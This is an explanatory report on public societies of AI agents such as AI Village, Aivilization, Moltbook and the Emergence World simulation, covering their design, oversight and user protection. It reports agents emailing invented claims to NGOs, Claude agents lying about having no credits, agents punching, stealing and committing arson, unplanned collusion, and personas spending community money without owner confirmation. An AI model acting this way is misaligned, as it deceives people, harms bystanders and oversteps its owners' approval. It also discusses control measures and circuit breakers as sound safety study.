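# Running a public society of AI agents: oversight, user-created agents, moderation and failures

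## What a public society of AI agents is and who runs it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can remember, choose actions and use tools. An agent society is a lasting shared environment where many agents interact. It is public if people outside the organisation that runs it can at least watch. Often they can also talk to the agents, steer them, or bring their own. The idea goes back to 2023, when researchers at Stanford and Google put about two dozen "generative agents" in a small simulated town and watched them plan their days and organise parties.

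The public versions came later. AI Village, which opened in April 2025, gives each agent a computer and puts them all in a group chat. Aivilization, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, is a simulated economy where the public creates the inhabitants. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion forum for agents. Social.AI is another such platform.

An open-ended society of AI agents has no fixed task or end date, and its operator (the organisation that runs the platform and can change or stop it) has not specified what it should produce. Most software that uses several agents, by contrast, has a job to finish. A team of coding agents, for example, stops when the program works. Real platforms are open-ended to different degrees. AI Village's staff do set goals, usually a new one each Monday, but the agents and their memories carry on from one goal to the next,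 and in some weeks the agents choose for themselves. The goals also leave a lot open. In May 2025 the staff asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's timeline of the project, the agents spent 33 days on this, at one point relying on a 93-person email list that had never existed, and about 25 people came to the celebration in a park.

It is harder to tell which outcomes an operator left open. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AIvilization v0*, report that better-educated agents in their economy ended up richer, with a rank correlation of 0.648 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). But the platform reserves some occupations for agents that have studied enough, so some link between education and wealth was likely whatever the agents did. Moltbook's designers built in less. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective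 Behavior of AI Agents*, found that a small share of Moltbook's agents and posts drew a large share of the activity and that attention to a post faded with time, much as on human forums. Unlike on human forums, upvotes grew more slowly than the size of the discussion. Even these patterns may not have emerged solely from the agents' interactions, because the models learned to write partly from human forums and owners can tell their agents what to post.

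### How an agent takes a turn

The model takes in text and images and outputs text. The software around it, which developers call the scaffold, provides everything else that makes it an agent. Adam Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes AI Village's scaffold in enough detail to follow a single turn.

1. The Village server assembles a prompt. It contains the staff's description of the agent's situation and tools, a reminder of the current goal, the agent's memory file, and the latest events: messages from other agents, and the agent's own recent actions with the thoughts it wrote down as it took them.
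2. The model replies in a set format that picks a tool from a menu, for example to click at certain coordinates, type some text, or send a message to the group chat.
3. The server carries out the action on the agent's own Linux computer and takes a screenshot.
4. The screenshot goes into a new prompt, and the model chooses again.
5. After every 40 actions, the software encourages the agent to write a note of whatever it wants to keep. The server adds the note to the end of the memory file and starts a fresh session, in which the agent sees the updated file.

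The last step is there because a model can only take in so much text at once. The memory file would eventually get too long as well, so past a certain length the agent has to shorten it, though the staff don't allow drastic cuts. An agent can also ask a search tool about a range of dates, and a second AI answers from the full chat transcript for those dates.

So an agent's past is mostly a text file it wrote itself, and the file can be wrong. The simplest failure is an omission. Binksmith mentions agents that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the Village by Christine Kozobarich, describes a failure that is harder to catch, in which several rounds of shortening preserve a conclusion but remove the doubts about it. During a game involving secret sabotage,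 a technical fault led the other agents to vote out an agent called Claude Code. The next day a Village administrator confirmed that the fault was real. The agents let the vote stand anyway, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". From then on, that claim could reappear in the agent's prompt with nothing to distinguish it from the true ones.

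Unless the operator swaps the model or its tools, anything that changes an agent's behaviour from one turn to the next comes through the prompt. Staff write the instructions in the prompt, the agent writes the memory, other agents write the chat, and strangers write the web pages and emails that appear in the screenshots. Anyone who can get text into one of these parts has some influence over what the agent does next.

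Aivilization's agents run in a more elaborate loop and a much narrower world. A planner splits an agent's long-term goal into parallel branches, such as trading or personal development, and picks the sub-task that best fits the current situation. Before the agent acts, a simulator checks the proposed steps against the platform's rules. Each action must pass four yes-or-no tests, which cover the agent's physical state, its inventory, the market, and its access to jobs and education. Other agents keep acting in the meantime, so an agent may no longer be able to afford a purchase it planned. If that happens, the software repairs the plan or starts it again.

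People can steer an Aivilization agent by giving it an instruction that changes its goals or next actions. The long-term goals they set go into its long-term memory and keep shaping what it does. Fan and colleagues found that more heavily steered agents showed larger short-term changes in their profiles, the written self-descriptions that the software maintains. This is a correlation from the live platform, where people chose which agents to steer and when, so it doesn't show how much of the change the steering caused.

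### Hosted and connected agents

AI Village uses hosted agents, which run on the operator's servers with a model and tools that the operator chose. Moltbook uses connected agents, which run on their owners' machines and reach the platform through an interface for programs. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), people create agents with a program called OpenClaw and then direct them to join the forum. OpenClaw runs on the user's own hardware, where it can read and manage files and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal.

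This changes what an operator controls. AI Village's staff can pause every agent by stopping the server, and they can read each prompt and action. Moltbook's operator can remove a post or block an account, but the agent keeps running on someone's laptop, with whatever access its owner gave it. The operator also doesn't see the agent's memory or instructions. If a post on Moltbook misleads an agent into doing something harmful, the damage may well be to the owner's files, outside Moltbook.

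An operator can let the public create agents and still be able to shut them down if the agents run on its own system. On Aivilization, for example, people design an agent's appearance, personality and career, but the university's system runs it.

Operating costs also differ. Binksmith puts the cost of AI Village at around $10,000 a month for a little over 15 agents working four hours each weekday, or several hundred dollars per agent. The Decoder's *"Aivilization" experiment lets over 22,000 AI agents model what future societies could become* gives the university's figure for Aivilization as $2 per agent per month. Much of the gap is presumably because operating a full computer through screenshots takes far more computation than choosing moves in a simulated town. With connected agents, the operator avoids most of this cost because owners run the agents themselves. This is probably partly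 why a very small company could open a forum with a six-figure population.

### The parties involved

Besides the operator, four parties matter. An agent owner is the person or organisation that created an agent or connected it to the platform. A participant is anyone who watches, talks to, steers or owns agents there. A bystander is someone the agents affect who never chose to take part, such as a staff member at one of the more than 50 NGOs that AI Village's agents emailed in October 2025. The model developer is the company that trained an agent's language model, and it usually has no say in how the platform works.

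One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. At AI Village the operator also owns every agent, so there is little doubt about whom to ask when one misbehaves. On Moltbook, by contrast, a single post can involve an owner who wrote the agent's instructions, a developer who trained its model, and an operator who only displays the post.

Model developers can force an agent out even if its operators want to keep it. When a developer shuts down an old model, the AI Village agent that runs on it has to leave. Departures are otherwise rare, although the staff have retired a few agents that could not work with the scaffold or kept disrupting the others.

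### The platforms and where they stand in December 2026

AI Village is a project of AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of current AI systems. Binksmith describes AI Digest as a charity, and the AI Village newsletter carries the copyright of Sage Future Inc. The Village began with four agents running two hours a day. Their first goal was to raise money for a charity of their choice, and they raised $1,984. The staff add new frontier models as the leading developers release them, and usually put the strongest model from each of these developers in one chat room and the rest in another. In June 2026, Binksmith gave figures of over 15 agents and four hours a day. Kozobarich gives 27 agents and eight hours a day, also in 2026. Her count is probably the later one, since Binksmith says the staff hoped to reach eight hours a day. The project appears to be still running. In late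 November 2026, AI Digest's home page, *Interactive AI explainers*, was offering grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for research on the Village's data and listed several write-ups more recent than July's.

Aivilization comes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the company Bauhinia AI. Its agents must eat and rest, make goods from fixed recipes, and trade in markets where each purchase moves the price. People can chat with their agents, influence their careers and make housing decisions for them, and at the end they receive a "life report" on how each agent fared. At first the university gave access codes to leading universities, AI companies and game studios, and others could get one through social media activity or a donation. The Decoder reported that the run would end on 30 September 2025. In their 2026 paper, Fan and colleagues still call Aivilization a deployed, persistent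 society, but most of their evidence comes from retrospective analysis of existing data, and it is unclear whether the public can still add agents.

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, with Ben Parr as co-founder. The site looks like Reddit, and agents post, comment and vote on it while their human creators "sit on the sidelines and watch", as Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) puts it. It drew enormous attention in its first weeks, along with doubts about how much of the content came from agents acting on their own. On 10 March 2026 Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook, but did not disclose the terms. Schlicht and Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, and Neowin reported that the sale was due to close by the end of that month. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told staff in an internal memo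 that existing users could continue using the site, though his wording suggested the arrangement was temporary. Nine months later Moltbook is still online under Meta, which also develops AI models, unlike the start-up that built the site.

| Platform | Who supplies the agents | What people may do | What the agents can reach | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | The operator | Watch, suggest goals to the staff, email the agents; viewers could also post in the group chat until August 2025 | A full computer, the open internet, email and GitHub; first contact with outsiders needs staff approval | Over 15 agents in June 2026; 27 in Kozobarich's account |
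| Aivilization | Members of the public design them; the operator runs them | Create agents, chat with them, steer them | The simulated economy and the other agents in it | Over 22,000 agents in 2025; "tens of thousands" in the paper by Fan and colleagues |
| Moltbook | Owners, from their own machines | Connect an agent and direct it; otherwise watch | The forum, plus whatever the owner's machine and accounts allow | About 185,000 active agents, over 4 million posts and 19 million comments in the data of Garcia and co-authors |

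The sizes in the table don't all count the same thing. AI Village's agents are individually known, and most run on different models. On Moltbook, it's less clear what counts as an agent. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* reports that a security lapse soon after launch exposed 1.5 million agent keys (the credentials agents use to log in) but only about 35,000 email addresses. There were about eight times as many exposed keys as agents that Garcia and co-authors found active. These figures are too rough to determine how many people were behind the agents, but the number of agents registered on a platform like this clearly isn't the number of independent participants, or even of active agents.

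## Deciding how open-ended the platform will be and testing it before launch

Much of what can go wrong depends on choices the operator makes before any agent runs. The operator decides who sets the agents' goals, how long the agents run, what they remember, whether their number can grow, and how far their actions can reach beyond the platform.

At AI Village, agents have mostly been riskier with assigned goals than with goals they chose themselves. When the staff let the agents choose in October 2025, they made generative art, news digests and NASA-themed bots, according to AI Digest. The agents sent their mass emails in weeks with assigned goals, such as reducing global poverty or making a popular puzzle game, probably because they could hardly do either without contacting strangers. Whether agents can reach a goal without involving outsiders therefore matters more than who picked it. If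 a platform sets no goals but its agents need energy to stay alive, survival becomes their goal.

Short sessions let staff review what happened before the agents continue, but lasting memory carries mistakes from one session to the next. During a contest to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and recorded the results in its memory as software faults, so it came to expect the next misclick to be a fault too. In their review of 2025, AI Village's staff say they can't tell whether a fresh copy of the model would have developed the same habit, because they run only one copy of each model. A test on fresh agents therefore reveals little about how agents will behave after months of accumulating memory.

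The number of agents matters because agents affect each other in pairs, and *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Four agents make 6 pairs and fifteen make 105. An operator can reduce the number of pairs that interact by splitting the group. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes four agents in one chat room and eleven in another in June 2026, each room with its own goal, which leaves 61 pairs sharing a room. A fixed population also lets the operator test the same group it will launch, which isn't possible once the public can add agents.

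### How far effects can pass outside

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, offers a vocabulary for the last choice. A "sandbox economy" is a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside world, and how much outside events can affect the agents. Agents in a permeable economy can deal with people and businesses outside it, while an impermeable economy is sealed. People can build either kind on purpose, or it can emerge as they adopt agents for other reasons. Tomašev and colleagues expect the default to be an unplanned, highly permeable economy, which amounts to agents joining the human economy.

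Tomašev and colleagues worry most about contagion, where a crisis among the agents sets off one outside. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a precedent. Many researchers attribute that sudden market collapse to automated trading programs reacting to each other faster than people could intervene. A currency that only agents use, with controls on exchanging it for real money, would be one partial barrier. But they say a completely sealed economy would be useless, since its value lies in its links to the outside. They suggest testing agents for higher-risk sectors in a sealed environment first.

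Aivilization is nearly impermeable, since little crosses its boundary except what owners tell their agents. AI Village is permeable by design, and its agents have sold real T-shirts. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls an economy's permeability. Moltbook is harder to classify because its operator does not control its permeability alone, and how much a post can do depends on the access that thousands of owners have given their agents.

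*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, is more specific about how to build the boundary. It recommends a sandbox in which the operator defines, monitors and gates every channel. Agents would get outside data only through vetted interfaces, and a person would check payments, code and messages before they took effect. The paper concedes that agents might overwhelm or manipulate those checkers, and it advises starting with narrow, well-defined uses. Both papers are proposals, so neither shows how well such a boundary holds in practice.

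### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Testing each agent by itself isn't enough. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures by what the agents want and what the operator wants from them. Agents with the same goal can fail to work together (miscoordination), and agents with different goals can fail to cooperate (conflict). In collusion, agents cooperate where the operator wanted them to compete. The authors then list seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

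- **Information asymmetries:** some agents know things that others don't, and can bluff or mislead.
- **Network effects:** a small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** training, or people's choices about which agents to keep, can reward bad traits.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents adapt to each other, and the adaptations feed on themselves.
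- **Commitment and trust:** agents can't make believable promises, or can make threats that are too believable.
- **Emergent agency:** the group has abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** attackers can use many agents at once, or spread an attack from one agent to the next.

Copied errors are the easiest of these problems to measure. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each article repeatedly in different styles. At first GPT-3.5 could answer about 96% of the questions from the text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. Each rewrite lost around 6% of the remaining answers, which might look tolerable in a test of a single agent. The numbers won't carry over to current agents, because these models are old and a rewrite for teenagers may drop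 a fact on purpose. But losses will still compound unless something in the group restores the missing facts. At AI Village, one agent's invented contact list spread to all the others in much the same way.

Agents can collude without planning to. When AI Village's staff had the agents compete at finishing online games, the agents announced in the group chat which games they were beating. Others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone, though nobody intended to undermine the contest. Pricing algorithms can do something similar with worse results. *Distributional AGI Safety* notes that economists have found these algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market, without any communication.

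Drift is a gradual change in how agents behave as they run. It can come from an agent's own memory or from the agents around it, and a short test would miss it. The most detailed attempt so far to observe drift is Emergence World, a simulation that the company Emergence AI described in May 2026.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small town with more than 40 locations, such as a library, a town hall and a police station, and gives it New York's time and weather, live news and limited internet access. Each agent has a record of events, a diary and a file on its relationships with the others. Agents can use more than 120 tools. About 30 are always available, and the rest appear only when they seem relevant or when certain conditions hold. For example, an agent can vote only at the town hall. Proposals can change the rules, add agents or remove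 them, and need 70% approval to pass.

Agents die if their energy runs out, and recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits, and the agents vote periodically on who deserves more. Their tools let them punch, steal credits and set buildings on fire, although the rules forbid all three.

The researchers ran five worlds of ten agents for 15 days each, with the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four worlds each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's web account, *Emergence World*, and everything else comes from the paper. A confirmed deception is a false statement that the researchers could check against the simulation's records.

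| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate, with real disagreement | 12 | 5 |
| Grok | 0, within about 4 days | 183 | A few proposals before the collapse | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | None | 0 | 0 |
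| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most votes, with approval near 55% | 15 | 12 |

The worlds failed in different ways. In the Grok world, one agent punched another on the first day, the victim hit back at once, and within 90 minutes others had moved on to threats and theft. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they didn't do what they needed to do to survive. The Claude world had the most confirmed lies, though an operator who counted only crimes would have ranked it the cleanest because it had none. Its agents announced that they had no credits and were about to shut down, and asked their neighbours for one, when they still had unspent credits.

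The mixed world is the most relevant to a public platform and the hardest to interpret. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper breaks down by agent. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by an agent called Kade. A Gemini agent had already burned down Kade's home and burned the library twice. Kade then threatened that agent once and stole from it twice. On its website, Emergence AI presents this as evidence that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers, but Kade could just as well have been retaliating. No agent set fires in the Claude world, so the experiment can't show how Kade would have reacted to arson there.

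Grok agents changed more, and in the opposite direction, breaking the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of better-behaved neighbours, but roles weren't spread evenly across the models. Gemini agents were the "conflict mediator" and "resource strategist" in the mixed world, and the agents with those jobs in the Grok world were heavily involved in the early fighting.

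The instructions also encouraged conflict. The "conflict mediator" was told to "manufacture productive conflict", and physical confrontation was one of the suggested methods. Every agent's prompt listed punching as a way to gain influence, though it also described punching as a crime. All the worlds used the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain why the worlds differed. But because of these prompts, the crime counts partly measure how readily each model plays a violent character.

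The evidence is thin for conclusions this broad. The researchers ran each configuration several times and report that the overall pattern held, but they publish detailed results for only one run of each and don't say how much the numbers varied. Because the ten agents keep provoking one another, they aren't ten independent observations. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The company reports 352 crimes for the mixed world, but the paper's breakdown has 237, and the paper attributes 28 arsons to one agent in one passage and 56 in another. All four models were cheaper versions, not their developers' best. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't rank models or establish causes.

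The company is less careful on its website, where it calls safety "an ecosystem property" and concludes that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation for autonomous AI. Such architectures are software with mathematical proofs that agents can't take certain actions, and the experiment didn't test any. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) identifies Emergence AI as an enterprise AI startup, so the company has a commercial interest in businesses taking these risks seriously and coming to it for help.

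A town that stays stable with one model can end up dead with another, even when the rules and starting point are the same. That is reason enough for an operator to test the actual group of agents before letting anyone in.

### A staged launch

The operator should first run a **closed trial** using the models, prompts and memory software it plans to launch, but with dummy email, dummy payments and a copy of the web. It should run each set-up several times and swap the models between roles, which would have settled some of the doubts about Emergence World. To see what the group adds, it should also give the same task to a single agent. When AI Village's staff did this, the lone agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. When they repeated the games contest without a group chat, agents stuck with the first game they landed on.

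A one-week test before launch is too short because some problems appear later. In Emergence World, an AI classifier that checked every action flagged nothing in the Claude world for the first nine days, and then flagged 29 deceptive statements. Kade's retaliation came on day ten. Crime rates had diverged within the first week, which led Akkil and colleagues to suggest that early data could predict how a society ends up, but two or three weeks would be a more sensible minimum. Agents with lasting memory never stop changing, so it also makes sense to keep a closed copy running after launch and try new models there first.

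**Hostile testing** should include attacks by agents. Hammond and colleagues note that developers usually test a system against a malicious human user, which leaves out other agents and the messages between them. An operator can cut off a resource, take down a service, or plant an agent that lies, impersonates others or secretly works with a partner. Emergence World's software can stage all of these, but the published study reports no results from them. A simple test is to give one agent a harmless false claim and count how many others repeat it each day.

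At this stage, the operator should also test its controls for slowing or stopping agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" that trigger when activity between agents suddenly jumps or one group takes most of a resource. They respond in steps, from slowing down a single agent to pausing everything.

**A limited public trial** then lets in a capped number of people for a fixed period, while staff approve anything that leaves the platform. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a roughly similar trial, in which 239 personal agents ran in one community for four weeks and participants sent them 4,866 messages. With a fixed end date, the trial stops unless the operator decides to continue it.

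It is best to write down the criteria for each step before seeing any results. The criteria below are based on the failures described above and are a starting point, not an established standard.

| Stage | Widen access when | Turn back when |
|---|---|---|
| Closed trial | Repeated runs end up in a similar place, and staff can explain the exceptions | The group does harm that no agent did alone |
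| Hostile testing | Planted falsehoods die out, and every pause works the first time | A falsehood or attack reaches most agents before staff notice |
| Limited public trial | A full trial passes without harm to bystanders, and staff keep up with their checks | Agents get around the approval step, or staff fall behind |
| Each later expansion | The previous one has run for several weeks without new kinds of failure | A failure appears that the last expansion could have caused |

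AI Village grew gradually. From April to June 2025, four agents ran for two hours a day, or 8 agent-hours daily. On 18 July the staff extended the day to three hours, which with seven agents made 21 agent-hours. They extended it to four hours on 22 October, and by the end of the year ten agents were running four to five hours a day, or 40 to 50 agent-hours. Kozobarich's later figures of 27 agents and eight hours a day would make 216. The staff also tightened control as the project grew by closing the group chat to the public in the summer of 2025, removing the o3 agent after it had repeatedly spread false information, and adding guidance after incidents.

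This growth was gradual, but it wasn't staged in the sense above. The staff say they extended the hours because they had more funding, and don't mention any test that the agents had to pass first. In October, the goal of reducing poverty began on the 20th, and two days later the hours went up and a new model joined. Over that goal and the next, the agents tried to send around 300 emails, most of them containing invented claims, and the staff found out afterwards. Because the changes came so close together, it is hard to say what contributed. Oversight didn't obviously increase to match the growth, either. When the agents were running 20 hours a week, AI Village's staff typically sent an opening message and one to four more during the week. For ten agents, that is two to five messages per 200 agent-hours, though staff could read far more than they replied to.

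### The case for testing in the open

AI Village's staff would have reason to object to much of this procedure. They built the Village because tests in controlled settings don't reveal what agents do with an open-ended goal and the real internet, and some of what they learned depended on real people. During the merchandise contest, viewers told the agents elaborate false stories about a surge in squirrel-themed stock. The agents also sent holiday thank-you notes as "acts of kindness", which recipients experienced as spam. Sending the notes to a dummy inbox would not have revealed that reaction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that full insulation protects well but reduces realism.

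Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. By late 2025 the Village's agents often assumed that they were in training or an evaluation, and Gemini 3 Pro called its surroundings "this simulation". It was on the open internet at the time, so agents can still suspect a test after a public launch.

The argument is strongest for behaviour that depends on how strangers respond, but much of the agents' behaviour doesn't. Agents with no public to talk to still lied about resources, copied errors, retaliated and failed to stay alive. The Village's invented claims to NGOs would probably have appeared in a test with a dummy outbox too, without wasting anyone's time. The staff write that all of these events could have been foreseen, although their severity and form were hard to predict. A closed trial can catch the foreseeable problems. To find the rest, an operator needs real people,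 and it can start with people who have agreed to take part.

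## Deciding what people may do on the platform and protecting them

An operator can let people watch the agents, talk to them, steer them, or join them as users whose posts the agents answer and whose plans the agents handle. A platform can offer several of these roles at once.

| Role | What people gain | What they risk | What the operator risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | A view of how agents behave over weeks or months | Believing false things the agents write | Little, though viewers can't correct the agents either |
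| Talking | Answers, entertainment, a chance to help | False answers, and private details that end up in an agent's memory | Distracted agents, and results it can't credit to the agents alone |
| Steering | An agent that works on their goals | Not knowing which instructions will last | Agents that carry out harmful instructions |
| Living among agents | Attention, advice, introductions to other people | Overload, loneliness, dependence | Duties to minors and to people in distress |

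It is hard to let people talk to an agent without also letting them steer it, because their messages go into its prompt and it may act on them. AI Village had this problem in its first weeks.

### AI Village's open chat

From April to August 2025, anyone watching AI Village could write in the group chat that the agents used to coordinate. The agents' first goal was to raise money for charity, but many visitors asked them to do other things. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that people got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make arcade games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to teach maths in Spanish. Others asked for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw. Some visitors led the agents to attempt a page on OnlyFans, a site best known for pornography. The staff introduced chat moderation earlier than planned, apparently because of messages like that.

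Visitors also helped the agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once wrote an email to thank donors and made up an address to send it to. A person had to point out that the address didn't exist and that debugging wouldn't help. Binksmith says the early agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do next that they needed this kind of help to make any progress.

Newer models needed the chat less, so by August it had lost much of its value to the agents. It also made the results harder to interpret. The staff wanted to be confident that the agents had come up with their strategies themselves, but a stranger's suggestion could be behind almost anything the agents did. That was a reason to close the chat for research, but an operator that runs a platform mainly to entertain people might reasonably have kept it open and accepted the distractions.

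People still email the agents suggestions now that the chat is closed, although Binksmith says the agents often don't read their email. But closing the chat lost the Village viewers who could point out the agents' mistakes. When the agents emailed invented claims to NGOs about two months later, a viewer might have spotted the problem before the staff did, but could no longer tell the agents in the chat.

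A platform could keep most of this benefit with a narrower channel, where viewers flag apparent mistakes to the staff, who decide whether to pass them on. AI Village already handles suggestions for new goals roughly this way, through Discord and Twitter.

### Steering through an agent's memory

Aivilization separates the kinds of message that AI Village's chat mixed together. Fan and colleagues describe three channels, which affect different parts of an agent's memory.

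Long-term goals go through the full planner and stay in long-term memory. A short command, such as buying a product or going to sleep, takes a quicker route through a small planner, which turns it into actions. The simulator checks these actions, and the outcome goes into short-term memory. Ordinary chat doesn't directly trigger any action. The agent reflects on the conversation afterwards, and parts of it may end up in its diary, its record of the relationship, or its profile.

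The quicker route seems to work about as well. In one controlled test, groups of 80 agents had to make computer chips as efficiently as possible. Agents with the full planner made 6.14 chips on average, and agents whose planner couldn't split a goal into parallel branches made 6.15.

Commands can have lasting effects that the owner never asked for. If an owner keeps sending an agent to the market, the software may eventually record trading as one of the agent's habits, which then influences the goals it picks. But owners can't use any of the channels to get around the platform's rules, so an agent whose owner tells it to become a chief executive still has to study for the job.

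Fan and colleagues found the link between steering and profile changes, mentioned earlier, by comparing each version of an agent's profile with the next. They turned each version into a list of numbers, *p*, based on the two- and three-character sequences in the text. The distance between two successive versions is

*d* = 1 − cos(*p*₁, *p*₂)

This is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no sequences in common. They then fitted a model of this form:

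*d* = agent's usual distance + effect of that day + effect of steering + controls + error

The first term accounts for everything about an agent and its owner that stays the same, and the second accounts for anything that affected the whole society on a given day. So the model compares the same agent in periods with and without messages from people. The controls account for each period's length and how far along the agent was in its history.

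In periods with at least one message, the distance was larger by 0.0030. The difference was 0.0040 with four to seven messages and 0.0084 with eight or more. With one message, or with two or three, it was too small to tell apart from chance. All of these differences are tiny, since successive profiles were about 0.76 apart on average and the largest difference is only about 1% of that.

Comparing each agent with itself rules out the explanation that keen owners have more changeable agents, but it doesn't account for why owners write when they do. An owner might write because the agent has just lost its job, which could change the profile by itself. Or an owner might notice an odd new entry in the profile and write to ask about it. To find out what steering causes, the operator could remind a random selection of owners to check on their agents, then compare those agents with the rest.

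The measure also tracks wording rather than meaning, so a profile that says the same thing in new words counts as changed. It also isn't clear which channel matters most. Only the owners' daily prompts had a statistically supported link to profile changes, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that strategic instructions have a deeper effect than commands or chat. But the estimate for chat was slightly higher, though less certain (0.0026, against 0.0022 for daily prompts).

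People who own agents in Aivilization therefore have good reason to expect that an instruction will stay in their agent's memory, but little evidence about how much it will change the agent. An operator that stores instructions this way should let owners see what the agent has kept and delete anything they didn't mean to be permanent.

### Living among agents

Users of Social.AI interact only with AI agents. A user picks types of follower, such as supporters, haters or pessimists, and when they publish a post, many agents reply almost at once. The app's maker, Friendly Apps, presents it as a remedy for loneliness.

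In *When Nobody Around Is Real*, Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) studied the app in two stages. They first gathered 971 comments about it from Reddit, Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, app reviews and news sites, and analysed the 883 usable ones. The largest group, 238 comments, was about risks. In 86 of these, people worried that bots would drown out humans online, and in 72 they dismissed the companionship as an illusion. Only 36 comments described or expected some kind of support from the agents. Brief praise (96 comments) was still more common than brief rejection (67). But people can comment on an app without having used it, and Yu and colleagues suspected that these opinions did not reliably reflect what users experience.

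Researchers asked 20 people who were new to Social.AI to use it every day for a week and keep a diary. Most were between 18 and 24, and recruitment started at a US university. The participants expected much the same from the agents as from a human audience: attention, encouragement, useful advice and a range of opinions.

At first, many participants had positive experiences. One said the flood of replies felt like being a celebrity. Another got restaurant recommendations and planned to follow up on one, and someone thinking about careers realised he hadn't considered job satisfaction. The researchers counted 75 positive passages in the diaries.

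They also counted 148 negative passages. In 80 of these, participants complained that the agents were all alike. The replies arrived together and repeated the same phrases, and choosing different types of follower didn't help much. The agents didn't talk to each other either, so people who usually just read social media had nothing to read unless they posted. Another 41 passages described the agents' sympathy as hollow. One man felt "lonelier than without using" the app by the fifth day.

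The other complaints were rarer but more specific to crowds of agents. In 13 passages, participants described exhaustion, because there were more replies than anyone could read and answering one produced more. In seven, they felt pressured, for example by agents that kept asking about progress on something a participant had mentioned days before. In another seven, they felt uneasy about the agents' position. One man felt bad that the agents kept generating replies for his amusement.

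The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that a week on Social.AI makes people lonelier. The participants had also agreed to use the app daily for a $10 gift card, which may explain some of the fatigue, since an ordinary user can just stop. The study also provides little evidence about dependence, which would take longer than a week to develop and would affect the users who choose to stay. None of the participants were under 18.

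Yu and colleagues suggest limiting how many agents can reply at once, spreading the replies out, and letting users choose how many agents are active. They also want agents to differ in outlook, not only in label. They didn't test these changes, but the first two would be easy to try.

Agents can also bring people together. In the four-week community trial that Cosmos Institute ran with the event organiser Edge City, each resident's agent negotiated with other residents' agents to find introductions worth making. The system identified 9,688 possible connections and showed people 572 of them, of which 147 led to a chat. The organisers also heard many stories of meetings that went well, including one between two people who discovered they shared a very niche hobby. The people who ran the trial reported these results themselves, and they didn't measure how many of the pairs would have met anyway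 in a village of a few hundred.

People were overloaded here too. After one talk, four or five people messaged the same man to ask for a meeting, and arranging the meetings became a burden. Each agent was doing what its owner wanted, but together they asked for more time than people had. The operator needs to limit how much a person receives from all the agents combined, because a separate cap on each agent wouldn't solve this.

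The trial's agents also made decisions in people's names. AI personas based on residents' values divided $10,000 of community money among proposals such as 3D-printer filament and a sauna. One owner said their persona voted much as they would have, but the residents didn't confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it. An agent should need its owner's approval before doing anything with real consequences.

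### Telling people what is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. A provider is roughly the organisation that develops a system or offers it under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the article. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, lists four conditions for the duty to apply. The system must count as AI under the Act, its maker must intend it to interact with people, the communication must be direct, and a person must be on the other end.

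Social.AI's followers seem to meet all four, and so do Aivilization's agents when they chat with their owners. The law firm William Fry says the guidelines give bots on social networks as an example, and the firm Stephenson Harwood says they also list companion devices and AI agents. An exception applies when it is already obvious that the other party is an AI, but William Fry calls it narrow, so an operator shouldn't rely on it just because its platform is famous for bots.

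Agents that only write to each other while people watch probably fall outside this duty. A separate duty to mark AI-generated content may cover what they write. For systems already on the market before August, the marking duty started on 2 December 2026, according to a European Commission press release (2026).

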